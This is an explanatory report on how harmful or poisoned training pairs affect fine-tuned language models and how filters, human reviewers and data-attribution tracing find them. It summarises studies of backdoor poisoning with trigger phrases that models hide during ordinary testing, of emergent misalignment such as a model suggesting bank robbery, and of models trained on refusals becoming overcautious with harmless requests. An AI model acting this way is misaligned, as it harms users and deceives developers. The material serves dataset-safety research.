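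These results come from small models, each trained only once per group and method, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The method also leaves disagreement within each group unresolved, because it treats the most common answer as the whole group's answer. If 45% of Republicans gave one answer and 40% gave another, the model learned to argue for the first and against the second.

Tuning can also move a problem from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to a survey question about religiosity with those of people in the US, China and Slovakia. They tuned a Polish model, Bielik, to the five American demographic profiles it represented worst. Its error on those profiles fell by 16.8% on average, but after tuning, the profiles it represented worst were all elderly Chinese people. The average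 change across the untargeted profiles was not significant, so an overall score would have missed this shift. The same method made a Chinese model, Qwen, worse on four of its five target profiles. The study tested only one survey question, but its results are a good reason to check each group separately.

Both 2026 studies deliberately trained models to express a group's opinions, which is a much stronger intervention than letting that group decide which pairs to drop. Filtering by one group would probably have smaller side effects, which would depend on how many pairs the group removed. A project whose reviewers mostly come from one group can check for side effects by training one model on the filtered data and another on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered data. People from several groups could then compare the two models' answers, including answers to requests unrelated to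 the removed pairs.

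## What missed examples do to a model, and what automatic filters catch

No combination of reviewers and voting rules catches every harmful pair. To find out how much the missed ones matter, researchers have added small numbers of known harmful pairs to clean training data and measured the effect on the model.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, took five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned each on five ordinary datasets for tasks such as summarising chats and turning questions into database queries. They then repeated the training with 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs mixed in, all from a safety dataset labelled for harm. Afterwards they asked every model 700 other harmful questions and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

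The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over the five datasets. The last column comes from a filtering test in which GPT-4o screened the 1,500 questions and missed 392.

| Model | No harmful pairs | 100 | 500 | 1,500 | The 392 that GPT-4o missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.1% | 35.5% | 59.9% | 62.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 2.0% | 34.8% | 55.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 18.2% |
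| Mistral 7B | 15.2% | 40.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 3.7% | 39.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 39.1% |
| Average | 4.7% | 23.9% | 50.1% | 56.8% | 30.8% |

After training on 100 harmful pairs, three of the models answered harmfully more than a third of the time, while the two Llama 2 models hardly changed until there were 500. Going from 500 to 1,500 added little for most models. Filtering 1,500 harmful pairs down to 500 would therefore help most models only a little, because most of the benefit comes from getting the number close to zero.

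GPT-4o removed 1,108 of the 1,500 questions, or 74%, but this prevented only half of the increase in harmful answers. With Gemma and Qwen, the 392 remaining pairs had about the same effect as 100 random ones, so the pairs GPT-4o missed were probably milder than average. With Mistral, the remaining pairs had nearly as much effect as the full 1,500.

GPT-4o was the best of the five filters Yang and colleagues tried. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, removed 1,075 questions; Llama Guard 2 removed 860, ShieldGemma 771, and OpenAI's Moderation API 602. These counts may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the harm labels applied to each question and answer together, whereas the filters seem to have judged the questions alone. For example, a harmless question about losing weight quickly could have an answer that recommends starvation.

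### The number of bad examples or their share

The same miss rate leaves more unsafe pairs in a larger dataset. If 1% of pairs are unsafe and reviewers miss a fifth of them, a dataset of 10,000 pairs keeps 20 unsafe ones and a dataset of a million keeps 2,000, although the share is 0.2% in both. The larger dataset is much riskier if the effect on the model depends on the number of unsafe pairs, but the two are equally risky if it depends on the share.

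In deliberate poisoning, the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, in which an attacker plants examples that make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included documents planted to make the models write gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

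Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to instruction data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the phrase was present. Whether the attack worked still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally, so a developer who tested them with ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

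Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the safety training that commercial models normally receive.

The results in the table also suggest that the number of harmful pairs matters when there is no special phrase. Gemma gave harmful answers 51.1% of the time after training on the database-query dataset, where 100 harmful pairs made up about 0.13% of the data, and 34.6% of the time after training on the smallest dataset, where 100 pairs made up about 2%. The comparison is loose because the two datasets also taught different tasks.

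### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Training on some bad answers can change a model's behaviour on subjects those answers never mention, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In one example from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

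A team at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers in training datasets of 6,000 examples. Models misbehaved on unrelated questions when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had this effect only at 75%. The team also split the model's internal activity into many features, including a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. At 5% bad data, this feature was already more active, though the model's answers still passed the test for misbehaviour. A developer who checks only a model's answers could miss this early change.

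The damage in this case was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and almost all of its misaligned answers on the main test disappeared. In a wider test, however, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) describes a similar experiment with GPT-4o, but its account is inconsistent. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data did not harm moral alignment, but according to the discussion, dangerous and misaligned outputs rose tenfold at the same levels. The OpenAI figures are safer to rely on.

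Bad examples also differ in how much they affect a model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% they estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard scored as most harmful had no significant effect. Two filters with the same miss rate could therefore leave models with different rates of misalignment.

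Training on just 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it. In the OpenAI experiment, 300 bad examples mixed with 5,700 good ones produced no visible misbehaviour. The models and subjects differed, but the contrast suggests that good examples on the same subject offer some protection against misalignment, though they offered none against backdoors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that reported rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training method, so none of these percentages is a safe limit for another project.

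### Stray offensive pairs

These experiments are less informative about the toxic pairs that volunteers might leave in a dataset like Aya's. An attacker's examples all train the model to give one response to a rare phrase, and nothing in the clean data contradicts them. The harmful pairs in Yang and colleagues' experiment covered many subjects, but most trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Volunteers' toxic pairs might include a sexist joke, a slur in a film review and an insulting answer about homework. These have much less in common, and thousands of polite answers to similar prompts train the model to be polite instead.

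Stray offensive pairs plausibly do less damage than the same number of planted ones, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. A project could add 20, 200 and 2,000 abusive completions to a small clean dataset and to a large one, and count how often the resulting models insult people who ask ordinary questions. That would also show whether the number of abusive completions or their share of the dataset matters.

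The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data. The OpenAI team found broad misalignment only if training had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model already had a mild problem. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team describes the work as preliminary, and it does not isolate the effect of toxic items.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* that harmless-looking examples can also weaken a model's safety training. Toxicity filters are not designed to find these examples.

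### Automatic filters on real prompts

A filter trained on one kind of text may do badly on another. In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and found that 7.1% were toxic. Four researchers did the labelling. The team then tested existing moderation tools on part of the data.

| Tool | Toxic prompts it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
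|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% |
| A classifier trained on ToxicChat itself | 68.7% | 75.9% |

The first four tools were trained mostly on social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users tend to ask questions or give instructions, and a request for a racist speech can be polite. The last row shows how much a few thousand relevant examples help. These results are from 2023, so they describe the tools available when Aya and OpenAssistant were collecting data better than current ones.

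Perspective API's poor result also depended on its threshold. Lin and colleagues used the recommended threshold of 0.7 for that test. During labelling, they had used a threshold of about 0.04 and treated everything below it as non-toxic. In a trial, only one of 48 toxic prompts scored that low, and this step saved about 60% of the labelling. The tool can therefore help reduce how much people need to read, even if it is useless for deciding what to delete. With only 48 toxic prompts, though, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%.

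Filters also raise false alarms. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 conversations that OpenAI's Moderation API had scored as highly toxic and disagreed with the tool on 8% of them. In one of these disagreements, a programmer working on a web page asked "how can I remove these children?", meaning elements nested inside another element. In another, a user asked a model to rate the toxicity of quoted insults.

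### Tracing unsafe answers to training pairs

The filters described so far judge each pair by its text. Another approach asks which pairs push the model towards unsafe answers. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, developed a version that needs people to read fewer than 200 pairs out of more than 40,000. It works as follows:

1. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, screens the whole dataset and picks out a small set of suspicious pairs.
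2. People read these and discard the false alarms, which leaves a set of confirmed unsafe pairs.
3. The researchers calculate a gradient for the confirmed set. This is a long list of numbers that describes how training on those pairs would adjust the model.
4. They calculate a gradient for every other pair in the dataset and compare it with the first one.
5. They remove the 100 pairs whose gradients are most similar and train the model again from the start.

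The comparison in step 4 uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

cos(*g*, *h*) = (*g* · *h*) / (|*g*| × |*h*|)

where *g* is the gradient of the confirmed set, *h* is that of the pair under test, *g* · *h* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |*g*| is the length of *g*. A value of 1 means that both would adjust the model in the same direction, and 0 means that their adjustments are unrelated. Suppose a model had only two adjustable numbers and *g* were (3, 4). A pair with gradient (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and go near the top of the list. A pair with gradient (4, −3) would score 0. Real gradients have millions or billions of entries, so the team compresses each one to 8,192.

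Pan and colleagues found that starting from a model's unsafe answer and searching for the training pairs behind it worked poorly for long answers. Most of the words in such an answer are ordinary, so the search also turns up harmless pairs with similar phrasing.

They tested the method by hiding 97 unsafe pairs from ToxicChat among 41,573 ordinary conversations and 127 pairs in which a safe answer follows an unsafe prompt. The paper gives the share of unsafe pairs as below 0.025%, but these counts give about 0.23%. With Llama 3 8B, the method removed 100 pairs, including 51 of the 97 unsafe ones. WildGuard's top 100 included 46, and the top 100 from OpenAI's Moderation API included only 16. In a second test, with 65 unsafe pairs from the XSTest-Response dataset, the published percentages imply that WildGuard found 59 and the method found 57.

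Finding unsafe pairs is only useful if the retrained model improves. The next table shows how many test prompts drew an unsafe answer.

| Training data | Llama 3, ToxicChat (of 30) | Gemma 2, ToxicChat (of 30) | Llama 3, XSTest (of 20) | Gemma 2, XSTest (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 20 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| All data, unfiltered | 28 | 27 | 10 | 20 |
| After WildGuard removed 100 pairs | 27 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
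| After tracing removed 100 pairs | 26 | 20 | 1 | 3 |

Tracing did better than WildGuard in all four columns, although with 20 or 30 prompts a lead of one or two could easily be chance. Llama 3's poor result on ToxicChat fits the earlier finding about small numbers of unsafe examples left in the data. Removing about half of the unsafe pairs left more than 40, and the model still answered 26 of 30 prompts unsafely.

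Tracing can also find material that toxicity classifiers are not designed to detect. The team added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 biographies labelled with the person's occupation. With Gemma 2, 67 of the 100 examples the method picked out were biased ones. After retraining, the gap in how often the model identified male and female physicians as physicians fell from 8 percentage points to 2. For Llama 3, it fell only from 16 to 14.

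Researchers have kept refining these methods. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests tracing on a small number of harmful examples hidden in a large clean instruction set, and *Concept Influence* (2026) checks its rankings by retraining models without the highest-ranked examples. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ between models, so a list of pairs to delete for Llama would work less well for Gemma. Tracing is therefore less useful to a dataset's publisher than to a model's developer.

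### Models first, then people

Neither filters nor reviewers are reliable by themselves, so a project can have a model screen everything and send the doubtful examples to people. The difficulty is identifying those examples. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, tried several ways of picking these out from conversations between programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

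People had to help because large models miss a lot of toxic material. On 898 conversations with human labels, Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, passed all 696 non-toxic conversations but caught only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. Programmers often express hostility through dismissive or condescending remarks, without swearing.

In their pipeline, a small open model called Ministral labels each conversation as toxic or not and, in the same step, scores it from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as whether it escalates and whether it contains subtle criticism. A second program, trained on the 898 labelled conversations, uses these scores to predict which conversations Ministral is likely to have mislabelled. People then read only those.

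In tests on the labelled data, the second program found 69% of Ministral's mistakes. Using Ministral's own confidence ratings found only 14%, because the ratings were usually high even when its answers were wrong. Checking for disagreement with another model found just 5%. A project that sends reviewers only the items a model rates with low confidence could therefore miss most of the errors.

Rahman and colleagues ran the pipeline on 124,757 conversations. It flagged 1,874 of them, about 1.5%. Two of the researchers read these in roughly 16 hours, or 31 seconds per conversation. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The final count was 946 toxic conversations.

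They also read 5,000 unflagged conversations to see what the pipeline had missed. Of the 4,800 that Ministral had labelled non-toxic, four were toxic. The team puts the overall accuracy at 99.9%, but that figure is high mainly because toxic conversations are so rare. At a rate of four in 4,800, the whole collection would contain about 100 undetected toxic conversations, or roughly a tenth of all the toxic ones. Because this estimate is based on only four cases, the true share missed could be between about 3% and 22%.

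The reviewers could see Ministral's label and explanation, which may have influenced them. They also had similar backgrounds, and they agreed closely on 200 conversations that they both read (a kappa of 0.78). A more varied group would probably have disagreed more often about which remarks were condescending. The pipeline reduces how much people have to read, but the project still has to decide whose judgement to use.

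If the same share of Aya's 138,844 original pairs needed review, people would have to read about 2,100, which would take around 18 hours at the same speed. In practice it would take longer, because the project would need readers for 65 languages and, to train the second program, several hundred labelled pairs for each language or group of similar languages. It would also need a first model that works well enough in Zulu and Sindhi to detect insults.

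Open datasets handle automatic screening differently. Pan and colleagues took their ordinary conversations from UltraChat 200k, which they describe as a "heavily filtered" version of a larger collection, but that description doesn't specify what kind of content was filtered out. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, keeps unsafe messages and includes scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, so developers can choose their own cut-off. A publisher that removes items can give developers similar information by naming the filter and its threshold, and by reporting how many items it removed and how many of the removed items were checked by people.

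### Keeping hostile prompts that have good answers

A pair with a toxic prompt can be a good training example, as the expert replies to hate speech showed, and a filter that deletes every such pair would lose it. In the 500 conversations that Schneider and colleagues read, most of the toxicity came from users, who either wrote abuse or asked the model for it.

The retraining results for Gemma 2 give some evidence that safe answers to hostile prompts make a model safer. After retraining on the data left when tracing had removed 100 pairs, the model gave 3 unsafe answers to the 20 XSTest prompts, compared with 14 after training on ordinary conversations alone. It did better even though the filtered data still contained unsafe pairs, probably because that data also contained most of the 121 pairs in which a safe answer followed an unsafe prompt. The ordinary conversations did not include these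 pairs. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same benefit. Llama 3 gave no unsafe answers after training on ordinary conversations and one after filtering, so it did not show this benefit.

Keeping these pairs means that someone must read each one to confirm that the answer is good. If nearly all the good answers are refusals, the model may also start refusing harmless requests, which was a risk with the Aya team's preamble. It helps to include other kinds of answer, such as a factual rebuttal or a calm reply to an insult.
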